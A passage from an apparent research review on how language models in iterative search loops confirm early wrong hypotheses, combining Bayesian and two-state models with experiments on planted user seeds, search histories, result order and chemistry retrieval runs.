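A document that does not assert X halves the odds of X under either set of rates, since 0.4/0.8 and 0.1/0.2 are both 0.5. If three documents assert X and one does not, a reader who mistakenly uses the neutral-query rates gets odds of 13.5 to 1 in favour of Hale. The correct odds are about 0.7 to 1, so Hale probably did not design the lighthouse. When X is false, at least three of the four documents returned will assert it 82% of the time if the query names Hale, but less than 3% of the time if the query is neutral.

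ITER-RETGEN leaves the old draft out of the next prompt, but this doesn't solve the problem, and it removes the evidence that the query named Hale. Even with the query in its prompt, a model has no direct way to estimate how often such a query finds support for a false claim. Running a neutral search as well would provide results for comparison.

### Rabin and Schrag's model of confirmatory bias

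Psychologists have studied a similar habit in people. Rabin and Schrag (1999), in *First Impressions Matter*, describe a tendency to ask questions that would get a "yes" if a hypothesis were true, without allowing for how often they would get one if it were false. They note that such "soft" questions cause no bias in someone who knows how weak the answers are as evidence. That person would reach the odds of 1.6 to 1.

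Their mathematical model covers a related error, misreading evidence. A person starts with even odds on two hypotheses and receives a series of independent signals, each of which points to the true hypothesis with probability θ > 0.5. The person correctly reads signals that support the hypothesis they currently favor, but misreads a contrary signal as support with probability q. Unaware of these misreadings, the person updates by Bayes' rule.

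Once the person favours the false hypothesis, the next signal appears to support it with probability

θ* = (1 − θ) + qθ.

The false belief tends to grow if θ* is more than 0.5, which happens when q > 1 − 1/(2θ). For θ = 0.75, the threshold is q = 1/3, and at q = 0.5 about 13% of people end up permanently convinced of the false hypothesis, however many signals they receive. This rises to 48% if they start out 75% confident in the false hypothesis. That starting point is closer to the position of a model that has already written a wrong draft.

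In a retrieval loop, the query can make a model that reads every document accurately as overconfident as the person who misreads them. The invented rates for the lighthouse correspond to q = 0.75, so naming Hale in the query replaces three quarters of the documents that would not have supported him with documents that do. If X is false, the share of support rises from 0.2 to 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.8. If X is true, it rises from 0.6 to 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.9. More searching does not help if each new query names the model's current answer.

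Rabin and Schrag also show that people with this bias are right more often than not about which hypothesis is more likely, but on average too confident. People who have just changed their minds tend to be underconfident, because they discounted the evidence for their new view while they held the old one. By the same reasoning, if a model searches for Hale and then switches from Hale to Ada Venn, the case for Venn is probably stronger than the number of documents supporting Venn suggests.

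### A test based on predictable changes of mind

For a reader who updates correctly, the expected change in confidence is always zero, because the possible rises and falls, weighted by their probabilities, cancel out. Suppose a reader is 50% confident in X and about to read one document from the query that names Hale. If it uses the correct rates, its confidence will rise to 53% with probability 0.85 or fall to 33% with probability 0.15, which averages 50%. If it uses the neutral rates, its confidence will move to 75% or 33% with the same probabilities, which averages 69%, so it can expect to become more confident before it has read the document.

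He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this principle into a measure. They compared a model's confidence at the start of its reasoning, b, with the change in confidence by the end, Δb, and fitted the line

Δb = β₁b + β₀ + error.

The score is the slope β₁. A positive slope means the model tends to move further towards the side it already favoured. He and colleagues found this pattern in many models, on forecasting questions, debates about values and decisions on academic papers. On the forecasting questions, higher scores were associated with less accurate answers.

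The measure needs no answer key, which makes it attractive for live systems. But here a second model had to estimate the confidence from the text, and a positive slope cannot be used to tell whether the fault is in the model's reading or its choice of evidence.

### A two-state model of the loop

A simple model shows how these habits add up over several rounds. It is an illustration and does not describe any particular system. Let eₜ be the share of answers that are wrong after round t. In each round, a wrong answer becomes right with probability a (the correction rate), and a right answer becomes wrong with probability b (the corruption rate). Then

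eₜ₊₁ = (1 − a)eₜ + b(1 − eₜ).

The error rate settles at b/(a + b), where corrections and new errors balance. The starting error rate affects only how long this takes. The table compares two loops that both start with 30% wrong answers.

| Round | a = 0.4, b = 0.05 | a = 0.05, b = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.215 | 0.320 |
| 2 | 0.168 | 0.338 |
| 5 | 0.121 | 0.382 |
| Limit | 0.11 | 0.50 |

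Both loops turn only 5% of right answers wrong per round. This is enough to make the second loop's results worse, because it has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix. In its first round, it changes 3.5% of all answers from right to wrong and 1.5% from wrong to right.

In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived the same equation for models that revise their own answers without searching. They estimated the two rates from one round of revision and used them to predict accuracy in the next few rounds. The predictions closely matched five-round results across eight models and eight datasets, and accuracy ended at the same level when they changed the starting accuracy. *MarkovScale* (2026) uses the same two states and calls them a deliberate simplification. In these experiments, the model saw only its latest answer.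 A retrieval loop accumulates documents and notes, so its rates are less likely to be constant.

Measured rates differ widely, even when the model doesn't search. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Tianzhu Zhang (2026) counted how answers changed after one revision. The last column below is b/(a + b), calculated from those counts. All figures are percentages.

| Model and task | a | b | Wrong at first | Wrong after revision | Limit if the rates stayed constant |
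|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, school maths | 35.0 | 19.1 | 82.6 | 57.0 | 35.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B, school maths | 48.1 | 4.2 | 20.5 | 13.9 | 8.0 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, reading questions | 20.7 | 1.4 | 14.2 | 12.4 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, reading questions | 35.0 | 5.4 | 10.7 | 11.8 | 13.5 |

Llama 3.1 70B has nearly the same rates as the good loop in the illustration, but revision made it worse because it started below its limit. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task.

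Other researchers report better results. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) found that revision improved the pooled results on every benchmark it used, although Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse in a word game where it changed its first clue about 99% of the time. In *SIRIS* (2026), which tests whether models can detect when a simulator's errors undermine a recommendation, two recent models reviewed their own decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 wrong decisions and changed 10 right ones to wrong, while GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and changed 15 to wrong.

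The rates also depend on what the model reads before it revises. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) gave two small models the same 500 arithmetic problems and showed each the other's worked solutions. After reading Mistral's solutions, Llama 3.2 corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but spoiled 114 of its 419 right ones, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. After reading Llama's solutions, Mistral corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and spoiled 10 of its 173 right ones, so its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. In a retrieval loop, a query that selects misleading documents could similarly lower a and raise b.

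### Lock-in

If a stays constant and b is zero, the loop eventually corrects every error. This is no longer true if a shrinks quickly enough. Suppose that a starts at 0.4 and halves each round. The share of initial errors that the loop never corrects is

0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × … ≈ 0.39.

After five rounds, 40% of the errors remain, and further rounds correct almost none of them. If a stayed constant at 0.4, only 8% would remain. Some errors last forever whenever the correction rates of all the rounds add up to a finite number, which here is 0.8.

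The correction rate might fall because each round adds more text and more documents that agree with the error. Some evidence fits a falling rate. Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, studied six models over as many as five rounds of revision without retrieval. With open-ended answers, most of the useful changes came early, and later rounds turned more right answers into wrong ones. With multiple-choice answers, the models rarely corrected a wrong first choice in any round. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* found that revisions after the first added almost no new information.

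But the average correction rate can fall even if no error becomes harder to fix. Suppose half of the errors have an 80% chance of being corrected in each round, and the other half can't be corrected. The average rate is 0.4 in the first round and 0.13 in the second, because most of the remaining errors are ones that can't be corrected. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes something similar, that stronger models make "deeper" errors that resist correction. A researcher could distinguish this effect from lock-in by giving a model the same error with different amounts of accumulated text and documents.

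### Three steps in a correction

In a retrieval loop, a correction usually requires the search to surface counter-evidence, the model to open it, and the model to change its answer. The correction rate is then

a = P(surfaced) × P(opened, if surfaced) × P(answer changed, if opened).

With invented values of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.625 for the three probabilities, a is 0.4, as in the good loop above. If a mistaken query reduces the chance of surfacing from 0.8 to 0.1, a falls to 0.05, as in the bad loop. The error rate then rises towards 50%, even though the model reads and reasons as well as before. Reducing either of the other two probabilities by the same proportion would have the same effect on accuracy, so we can't tell from accuracy alone which step failed.

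The weakest step also limits how much improving the other steps can help. If the search surfaces counter-evidence only 10% of the time, a model that always opens it and always changes its answer still has a correction rate of 0.1. With b = 0.05, a third of its answers would end up wrong.

Xie and colleagues placed the counter-evidence directly in the prompt, so their results concern only the last step. Xiao and Yu also recorded surfacing and opening, and found that different models failed at different steps. The formula leaves out corrections made without opening a document, such as when a model finds the right name in a list of results or works out the answer again from memory.

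## Experiments that plant an early hypothesis

An experiment can measure the effect of an early mistake by planting a hypothesis in some runs and leaving it out of otherwise identical ones. Xiao and Yu did this with ten models.

### Fictional document worlds

Each "world" in the experiment is a collection of 19 to 29 very short documents about invented people and events, so a model can't answer from memory. One world has the question "Who was the author of the Tannerholt Meridian Tables?" Three documents name Dagny Vantiel, the right answer, and three name Maren Corvane. The evidence for Vantiel comes from first-hand records of the time and the evidence for Corvane from later records, so a careful reader has a reason to prefer Vantiel. The other documents are irrelevant.

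The model has a keyword search, which returns up to three titles with nine-word snippets, and a tool that opens one document. It may use the tools eight times in total before it must answer. Xiao and Yu ran 200 such questions in four versions:

- **No seed:** the question alone.
- **Wrong user seed:** the user adds "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure" and asks the model to check.
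- **Correct user seed:** the same message, but naming Vantiel.
- **Self-stated seed:** the prompt asks the model to state its own initial hypothesis in one sentence before it searches.

The study compared versions of the same question in pairs and counted an effect as detected only if it passed a significance test adjusted for the number of comparisons. It left Claude Fable 5 out of the seed comparisons because the model returned 63 empty responses out of 200 without a seed and 31 with a wrong seed.

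### Measuring where a query leads

Xiao and Yu measured the shares of runs that surfaced and opened counter-evidence. They also measured adoption, counting a run when a judge marked its answer wrong and the answer contained the wrong candidate's full name. This slightly overcounts adoption, because an answer can mention a name without choosing it.

Two other measures concern the queries. The name echo is the share of queries that contain the seeded candidate's name. The query-direction share is based on the results. A search counts as favouring the wrong candidate if it returns more documents for that candidate than for the right one, and ties count for neither. If run i has Tᵢ searches, of which nᵢ favour the wrong candidate, then

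share = (1/N) · Σ nᵢ/Tᵢ,

where N is the number of runs with at least one search. Suppose one run has two searches, one of which favours the wrong candidate, and another run has a single search that does. The share is (0.5 + 1)/2 = 75%. Despite its name, this measure reflects how the retriever ranks documents as well as what the model asked.

### Wrong hypotheses from the user

The table gives results without a seed and with a wrong user seed. All figures are percentages except the fall in accuracy, which is in percentage points.

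| Model | Fall in accuracy | Surfaced counter-evidence | Opened it | Adopted the wrong answer after opening it | Queries naming the wrong candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 76.0 → 20.5 | 75.5 → 20.5 | 19 → 12 | 14 → 79 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 75.5 → 34.5 | 75.5 → 33.0 | 1 → 0 | 15 → 68 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 75.5 → 66.0 | 58.0 → 25.5 | 2 → 6 | 0 → 15 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 75.5 → 75.0 | 74.5 → 67.5 | 23 → 45 | 12 → 8 |
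| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 75.5 → 75.3 | 75.5 → 73.7 | 1 → 25 | 1 → 16 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 75.3 → 75.4 | 75.3 → 74.4 | 5 → 18 | 0 → 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 75.5 → 75.5 | 73.5 → 75.0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | 79.5 → 80.5 | 76.5 → 78.0 | 1 → 1 | 10 → 14 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | 77.0 → 79.0 | 76.5 → 77.0 | 0 → 0 | 16 → 29 |

The two GPT-5.6 models put the user's candidate into most of their queries, so the keyword search favoured documents about that candidate. For Luna, the share of searches that favoured the wrong candidate rose from 40% to 84%. Each world has three documents for that candidate, exactly enough to fill a page of results, as in the lighthouse example. In the few runs where Luna still opened counter-evidence, it adopted the wrong answer no more often than without a seed.

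With a seed, Qwen3-Next opened counter-evidence in only 39% of the runs where it appeared, compared with 77% without one. MiniMax M2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, like GLM-5, opened it nearly as often with a seed as without one, but made more mistakes. MiniMax adopted the wrong answer in 45% of the runs where it had opened a document supporting the right one.

Opus 5, one of the three Claude models with no detected loss, named the wrong candidate in 29% of its queries, up from 16%, but still found counter-evidence as often as before. Searching for a doubtful name may do little harm if the model also runs a search without it.

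### Hypotheses the model states itself

In a retrieval loop, the mistake usually comes from the model's own text, so the self-stated seed most closely resembles self-confirming drift. Its effects on accuracy were small, ranging from −6.0 to +9.5 points across the nine models, and the only detected change was GLM-5's 9.5-point gain. Luna and Sol, which lost more than 40 points after a wrong suggestion from the user, showed no detected loss after stating their own hypothesis.

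This is evidence against the idea that models generally stick to whatever they write first. The evidence would be stronger if the self-stated and user seeds differed only in who stated them, but they also differ in content. A wrong user seed always names a candidate whom three documents support. When a model that has no prior knowledge of the Tannerholt Meridian Tables states its own hypothesis, it is very unlikely to guess "Maren Corvane" and may name someone else or nobody.

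This difference matters more with a keyword ranker. A name that appears in none of the documents adds nothing to any document's score, so a random guess can't retrieve false support. A mistake in ordinary use is more likely to retrieve some, because models tend to confuse real people and events that someone has written about. The ranker also makes Luna's result harder to interpret. Luna may have searched for "Maren Corvane" because it favoured that answer or because the user had asked it to check, and the search would return the same documents either way.

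A third difference is trust in the user. Correct user seeds raised accuracy by 2.0 to 30.5 points, and Luna gained the most. Luna followed the user's suggestion whether it was right or wrong, which could reflect deference, the effect of the name on the search, or both. In the self-stated condition, asking for a hypothesis did no detectable harm by itself, but this leaves open what happens when the model's own text names a wrong candidate that the collection supports.

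### Replaying a model's own wrong answer

Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, came closer to that case. They first asked models BrowseComp-Plus questions without giving them documents and recorded a wrong answer. If a model gave no usable wrong answer in five attempts, they borrowed the answer to a similar question. They then presented the wrong answer in a new conversation as the model's earlier, tentative guess and let the model search about 100,000 real documents with a dense retriever. The table shows the results for 100 questions, as percentages.

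| Model | Earlier guess | Correct | Gave the wrong candidate | Pages with the answer that the search found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | None | 29 | 2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen3.5 | Wrong | 26 | 10 | 51.4 |
| Nemotron | None | 13 | 3 | 24.6 |
| Nemotron | Wrong | 19 | 21 | 31.4 |

Qwen3.5 and Nemotron both repeated the planted answer more often, but their searches did not get worse at finding the right pages. The share of queries naming the planted answer rose by nine points for Qwen3.5 and two for Nemotron, far less than the 65-point rise for Luna. The pages Qwen3.5 retrieved differed from those of an ordinary run about as much as two ordinary runs differed from each other.

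Nemotron's accuracy didn't fall, so most of its repeated guesses must have replaced other failures rather than correct answers. Its apparent gain may be chance, since repeating the Qwen3.5 runs without any hint changed accuracy by four points. These results make a large retrieval effect look unlikely for these two models, but Pagadala and colleagues did not report how many of the retrieved pages supported the wrong candidate, so we can't tell whether the searches returned extra support for it.

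The same study separates the effect of trusting the user from the effect of the hint's wording. Models adopted 20.3% of wrong hints from the user and 14.7% of those placed in the assistant's own turn, but the hints were worded differently. With identical wording, the average difference was zero (+7 points for Qwen3.5 and −7 for Nemotron). The uncertainty is about six points either way, so the speaker could still have a modest effect.

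Pagadala and colleagues also turned search off and supplied passages containing the right answer. Nemotron still lost 16.1 points when its earlier wrong answer appeared as a confident statement, while three other models lost at most two. When the user insisted on the wrong answer, Nemotron lost 32.9 points and gpt-oss lost 12.6. Many of gpt-oss's losses were refusals to answer, which are less harmful than agreeing with the user.

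A smaller test with search on placed a page containing the answer at the top of the first results. The two models opened a document with the decisive passage in only 36% to 46% of runs. Putting that passage directly into the prompt raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron, compared with a neutral passage. Even with the correcting passage in its prompt, Nemotron gave no answer in 19 of 51 runs because it kept searching until it reached its limit.

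### Records of unproductive searches

A model's earlier queries are also part of its partial output, and they might steer a search even if they contain no false claim. Xiao and Yu tested this with questions that require four documents in sequence, such as "Which organization was founded by the curator of the Norwick Trials?" For this question, a separate trail leads from the event's organising committee to an unrelated company. They inserted ten searches along this trail into the model's history, as if the model had run them, and told it to continue.

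A run counted as switching strategy if at least one new search returned mostly documents from the productive trail. Qwen3-Next switched in 100% of runs with no history, 87% with ten neutral searches of similar length, and 23.5% with the dead-end searches. The length of the history therefore accounts for about 13 points of the drop, and its content accounts for 63.5.

Qwen3-Next was an outlier. The eight other models in this comparison always switched when they had no history or a neutral one. The dead-end history reduced switching by 3.6 to 17.4 points for seven of them and had no effect on MiniMax. The behaviour resembles a distractor latch, in which the model's reasoning settles on an irrelevant fact, although here the researchers supplied the whole path.

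They then rewrote the same work as a short summary and described it either as the model's own or as notes from a previous assistant. The description made no detected difference for any model. Qwen3-Next switched 8 points less often after someone else's notes, the opposite of what we would expect if it were attached to its own work, but the difference could be chance. The record's content seems to have mattered more than its source. This makes it somewhat more plausible that results from planted text carry over to text the model wrote, though a list of searches is not the same as a stated belief.

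An exploratory version rigged the results of the model's first five searches to favour the dead end, instead of inserting a history. Qwen3-Next reached an unrigged search in only 25 of 200 runs and switched in 24 of them. Opus 5 reached one in 199 runs and switched in 85% of them. Many runs with other models ended early, so those models' overall switching rates do not cleanly measure persistence.

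### The order of the results

A query that names a candidate can move that candidate's documents to the top of the results without removing the others. To isolate the effect of order, Xiao and Yu always filled the first page of results with one document supporting the wrong answer, one supporting the right answer and one neutral document. They changed only which of the two answers came first. The model could make three tool calls, enough to search once and open two documents.

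Nine of the ten models adopted the wrong answer more often when it came first, with increases ranging from 7.6 points for GLM-5 to 66.0 for MiniMax. For the tenth, Fable 5, too many responses were missing to tell. GLM-5's increase was small partly because it refused to choose an answer in 89% of runs. When the prompt instead contained the full text of all the evidence, an order effect was detected only in Qwen3-Next, at 7.5 points. Order may matter more when a model must make a tool call to read the evidence, but the two conditions also differed in how much text the model saw.

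Opening the second document, which had the right answer, protected some models from adopting the wrong one. When the wrong document came first, Opus 5 opened the right one in 58 runs and never adopted the wrong answer in those runs. It adopted the wrong answer in 43% of the other 142 runs. MiniMax opened the right document in 181 runs but still adopted the wrong answer in 66% of them.

### Two instructions that may help

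Xiao and Yu kept the wrong user seed and tried two additions to the system prompt. The first told the model to "explicitly search for evidence against your current leading hypothesis". The second told it to open at least one source for each candidate it had seen. The table shows the change, in points, from the wrong-seed runs without either instruction.

| Model | Seek contrary evidence: opened | Seek contrary evidence: accuracy | Read both sides: opened | Read both sides: accuracy |
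|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 | +30.0 | +20.0 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 | +0.5 | +11.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 | +4.0 | −12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

Asking for contrary evidence almost cancelled Sol's loss and recovered most of Luna's and Qwen3-Next's. The instruction to read both sides helped less, perhaps because it applied only to candidates the model had already seen. For example, if every result names Corvane, a model can follow the instruction without learning of Vantiel.

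In the other cases, accuracy and what the models opened did not change together. GLM-5 became 30.1 points more accurate with almost no change in what it opened, which is consistent with a fault in how it used the evidence. This gain was larger than the loss from the wrong seed, so the instruction must have done more than undo the seed's effect.

MiniMax opened more counter-evidence under the first instruction but became 10.5 points less accurate. The experiment does not establish why. Telling a model to doubt the leading hypothesis can also lead it to abandon a correct one. In the two-state model, this would raise the corruption rate along with the correction rate. These were exploratory tests on six models, but they are enough to show that counting the opposing documents a model opens is a poor substitute for measuring the accuracy of its answers.

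### How often models propose confirming tests

Another experiment uses no retriever and lets the model choose its own tests. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts a task that psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. The model receives three numbers that fit a hidden rule. It guesses the rule, proposes three more numbers, learns whether they fit, and guesses again, for 45 rounds.

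In one illustration, the hidden rule is that all three numbers are even, and the first example is 12, −36, −36. The model guesses that the second and third numbers must be equal. It tests 2, 4, 4 and then 4, 6, 6, gets a yes both times, and keeps its guess. Testing 2, 4, 6 would have exposed the mistake, because those numbers break the guessed rule but fit the real one.

Jhaveri and colleagues measured the ratio of tests that contradicted the model's current guess to tests that fitted it. The table gives this ratio as the percentage of tests that fitted the guess, for models that reasoned before each reply. It also gives the percentage of 80 games in which the model found the rule.

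| Model | No advice: confirming tests | No advice: rule found | Opposites: confirming tests | Opposites: rule found | Two rules: confirming tests | Two rules: rule found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 87 | 21 | 74 | 36 | 65 | 40 |
| Qwen3-14B | 84 | 34 | 79 | 48 | 71 | 58 |
| Qwen3-32B | 88 | 41 | 65 | 61 | 56 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 76 | 35 | 68 | 46 | 62 | 50 |
| QwQ-32B | 73 | 50 | 73 | 59 | 55 | 58 |
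| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60 | 73 | 57 | 78 | 57 | 78 |

The "Opposites" prompt told the model to pick a feature of the example and test numbers with the opposite feature. The "Two rules" prompt required the model to describe the numbers that fit and the numbers that don't as two named categories. Averaged over the two prompts, these models found the rule in 56% of games, up from 42%. For five models that answered without reasoning first, the average rose from 19% to 25% with "Opposites" and fell to 13% with "Two rules".

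Models that made fewer confirming tests tended to find the rule more often, but the link is inconsistent. QwQ-32B improved by nine points with the opposites prompt while making the same share of confirming tests. Turning reasoning on raised Qwen3-32B's success from 33% to 41% even though its share of confirming tests rose from 67% to 88%.

The researchers then trained Qwen3 models to imitate the tests that the opposites prompt had produced, so that the models would not need the prompt. The training also helped the 8-billion-parameter model solve competition maths problems when it could retry after being told its answer was wrong. It eventually solved 60% of one set, up from 33% before the training, and 40% of another, up from 30%. The 32-billion-parameter model showed no significant gain on either set. None of these tasks involved searching documents.

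### When a confirming test is sensible

A test that fits the current guess can be a good one. In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) call it a positive test, which examines a case that the hypothesis predicts will have the property in question. A negative test examines a case predicted to lack it. Either can prove the hypothesis wrong, depending on how the hypothesis relates to the truth.

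If the guess is "numbers increasing by 2" and the true rule is "increasing numbers", every positive test succeeds, and only a negative test such as 2, 4, 7 can reveal the error. If the true rule is "consecutive even numbers", the guess is too broad, and only a positive test such as 1, 3, 5 can reveal the error. The tester usually doesn't know whether the guess is too narrow or too broad.

Klayman and Ha show that positive tests are often the better bet. Let z⁺ be the chance that a positive test proves the hypothesis wrong, and z⁻ the chance that a negative test does. If the hypothesis covers the same share p of all cases as the true rule, then

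z⁺ = z⁻ · (1 − p)/p.

When fewer than half of cases have the property, z⁺ is larger. Suppose 10 people in 1,000 have a disease, and a doctor's hypothesis picks out 10 people, six of whom have it. Examining someone the hypothesis picked out has a 40% chance (4/10) of exposing an error, compared with about 0.4% (4/990) for anyone else.

Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this argument and reply that their hidden rules are generally broad. But some are narrow, such as "all prime numbers". Under that rule, testing 4, 6, 8 disproves a model's guess of "all positive", yet their measure counts this as a confirming test.

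The argument depends on the test being able to fail. In the number game, the player gets a "no" when the numbers break the rule. A search for "Josef Hale designed the Carrow Point lighthouse" rarely fails, because it tends to return support for Hale whether or not he designed it. A search for a complete list of Hale's buildings is also a positive test, but it can fail, because the list would omit the lighthouse if someone else designed it. Searching with the model's own hypothesis is therefore reasonable when the results would differ if the hypothesis were false.

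### People's search terms

People also search in the direction of what they already believe. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, ran 21 studies with 9,906 participants on subjects such as caffeine, nuclear energy and crime. The slant of people's search terms correlated weakly with their prior beliefs (r = 0.13 to 0.34), although in one study only 8% said they were looking for confirmation. The terms also affected what people concluded, as participants told to search for the health benefits of caffeine came away more positive about it than those told to search for its risks. Considering the opposite search beforehand roughly halved this gap, from 1.67 to 0.87 points on a rating scale, while running a second search did not help in a small study of 130 people. Changing the results worked better. When the search engine covered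 both sides whatever people typed, their beliefs changed, and they rated the results as no less useful or relevant. Leung and Urminsky expect less benefit for questions with one specific answer, such as a landmark's opening hours, which is the kind most retrieval experiments use.

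## What recorded runs of iterative systems show

Planting a hypothesis lets researchers control the mistake, but it can't show how often mistakes arise and spread when a system searches on its own. To find that out, researchers record ordinary runs and look for where the runs went wrong. The chemistry experiment by Astaraki and colleagues, in which models did better with a retrieval loop than with ideal evidence, includes an unusually detailed analysis of this kind.

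### Chemistry questions with up to five searches

The test set has 1,186 short-answer questions based on chemistry preprints, Wikipedia and the PubChem database of chemical compounds. Each question takes one to four hops, meaning facts the model must connect in sequence. The correct intermediate answers are also available, so researchers can compare each run with the correct path.

The loop works as follows:

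1. The system searches with the original question, using a dense retriever trained on chemistry text, and gives the model ten passages.
2. The model writes a partial answer stating what it has established so far.
3. The model then either gives its final answer or writes a query for the next missing fact.
4. After a new search, the model sees all ten new passages and the best two from each earlier search. It returns to step 2, up to a limit of five searches.

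The original question stays in the prompt throughout, along with the earlier queries and partial answers. Astaraki and colleagues compared this loop with two other conditions. In one, the model answered from memory, and in the other, it received all the paragraphs used to write the question at once, with no irrelevant text. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Memory | Ideal evidence | Retrieval loop |
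|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0 | 73.9 | 87.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended reasoning | 39.8 | 73.3 | 86.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, standard | 37.5 | 68.1 | 84.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.3 | 73.9 | 84.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 39.0 | 72.5 | 82.3 |
| GPT-4o | 32.3 | 56.3 | 82.0 |
| GPT-5 | 45.1 | 71.7 | 80.9 |
| GLM 4.6 | 35.5 | 72.5 | 78.7 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 40.9 | 72.3 | 77.7 |
| Mistral Large | 32.3 | 72.6 | 75.3 |
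| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.1 | 53.5 | 70.4 |
| Average | 37.2 | 69.1 | 80.9 |

Every model did best with the loop. The number of questions that none of the eleven models could answer fell from 73 with ideal evidence to 21 with the loop.

### How much of the gain comes from reasoning

In the loop, models without built-in reasoning wrote partial answers along the way, which gave them a chance to reason. With ideal evidence, the same models wrote only a short answer, averaging ten tokens for GPT-4o. This gives the loop an advantage in the comparison that is unrelated to searching. Astaraki and colleagues therefore ran a control in which they gave three of the models the ideal evidence and told them to reason step by step.

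| Model | Ideal evidence | Ideal evidence with reasoning | Retrieval loop | Share of the gap closed by reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.3 | 78.1 | 82.0 | 85% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, standard | 68.1 | 81.5 | 84.5 | 81% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended reasoning | 73.3 | 83.2 | 86.1 | 78% |

For these models, about four fifths of the loop's advantage came from reasoning over the evidence. The remaining advantage was 2.9 to 3.9 points, or 34 to 46 questions. Longer output doesn't fully explain it, since in the control the standard version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote more than in the loop (910 tokens against 715) but scored lower.

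Astaraki and colleagues attribute the rest to alternating between searching and reasoning, which keeps the model focused on one step at a time. Another possible reason is that five searches can return up to 50 passages, some of which may state a fact more clearly than the single paragraph supplied for each hop.

### Answers that the loop loses

A higher average accuracy can hide losses on individual questions. With the retrieval loop, Mistral Large correctly answered 13.8% of the questions after failing on them both from memory and with ideal evidence. But it also got about 11% wrong that it had answered correctly with ideal evidence, so its overall accuracy was only 2.7 points higher than with ideal evidence.

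On average, 6.7% of the answers that models got right from memory became wrong in the loop. The rate was 14.1% for Mistral Large and 11.7% for Llama 3.3, but only 2.7% for the standard version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

These figures give a rough correction rate (a) and corruption rate (b) for the whole loop, treating the answer from memory as the starting point. The corruption rate is 0.067. Combined with the average scores, this implies that the loop corrected about 74% of the answers that were wrong from memory, so a is about 0.74. The loop turned a correct answer from memory into a wrong one on about 2.5% of all questions, which accounts for roughly one in eight of its wrong answers.

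Some of the losses may be chance, because a model doesn't always give the same answer to the same question. Running the model from memory a second time would show how many answers change without retrieval. Astaraki and colleagues suggest three other causes: models trained to favor supplied text over their own knowledge, conflicting passages, and an early irrelevant result that leads the reasoning off course. Only the last requires more than one search.

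### Distractor latches

In a distractor latch, the search fixes on a wrong entity that resembles the right one. In chemistry, the wrong entity is often a related family of compounds. For example, a question may require facts about phenoxyl compounds while the system keeps retrieving passages about benzylic ones. Astaraki and colleagues flagged a run if the family that dominated its retrieved passages was not on the correct path.

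The rate ranged from 11.1% of questions for GPT-5 to 24.2% for Mistral Large. On questions that the models could not answer from memory, average accuracy was 30.9% in runs with a latch and 84.8% in runs without one.

This difference of 53.9 points does not measure how much harm a latch does. A question about an obscure compound with well-documented relatives is likely to produce a latch, because the retriever finds mostly passages about the relatives. It is also likely to produce a wrong answer for other reasons, such as the model's poor knowledge of the compound. An invented example shows how large a gap this can create. Suppose latches have no effect on accuracy at all:

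| Type of question | Number | Share with a latch | Accuracy, with or without a latch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80 | 5% | 90% |
| Hard | 20 | 70% | 15% |

Latches then occur in 4 easy questions and 14 hard ones, and the expected accuracy for those 18 is 32%. For the other 82, most of which are easy, it is 85%. This gap is nearly the same as the study's, even though preventing latches would not improve accuracy. Comparing runs of the same question with and without a latch would remove the differences in difficulty.

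The real effect of latching is probably between zero and the full gap. If latching caused the whole gap, preventing every latch would raise accuracy on these questions by about 6 points for GPT-5 and 13 points for Mistral Large.

A latch can also occur without feedback, since the flag depends only on what the system retrieved. If the first search already returns mostly benzylic compounds, the cause is the retriever or the collection, because that search uses only the original question. A latch that begins after the model has written a partial answer is more likely to be self-confirming drift. Even then, someone would have to run a neutral query to check whether the model's wording had brought back the wrong family.

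The same selection problem affects comparisons between short and long runs. Accuracy fell as the number of searches rose, but Astaraki and colleagues point out that newer models answer many easy questions after one or two searches, so the later searches deal mostly with hard ones. The drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that each additional search does harm.

### Does dropping an entity mean drift or correction?

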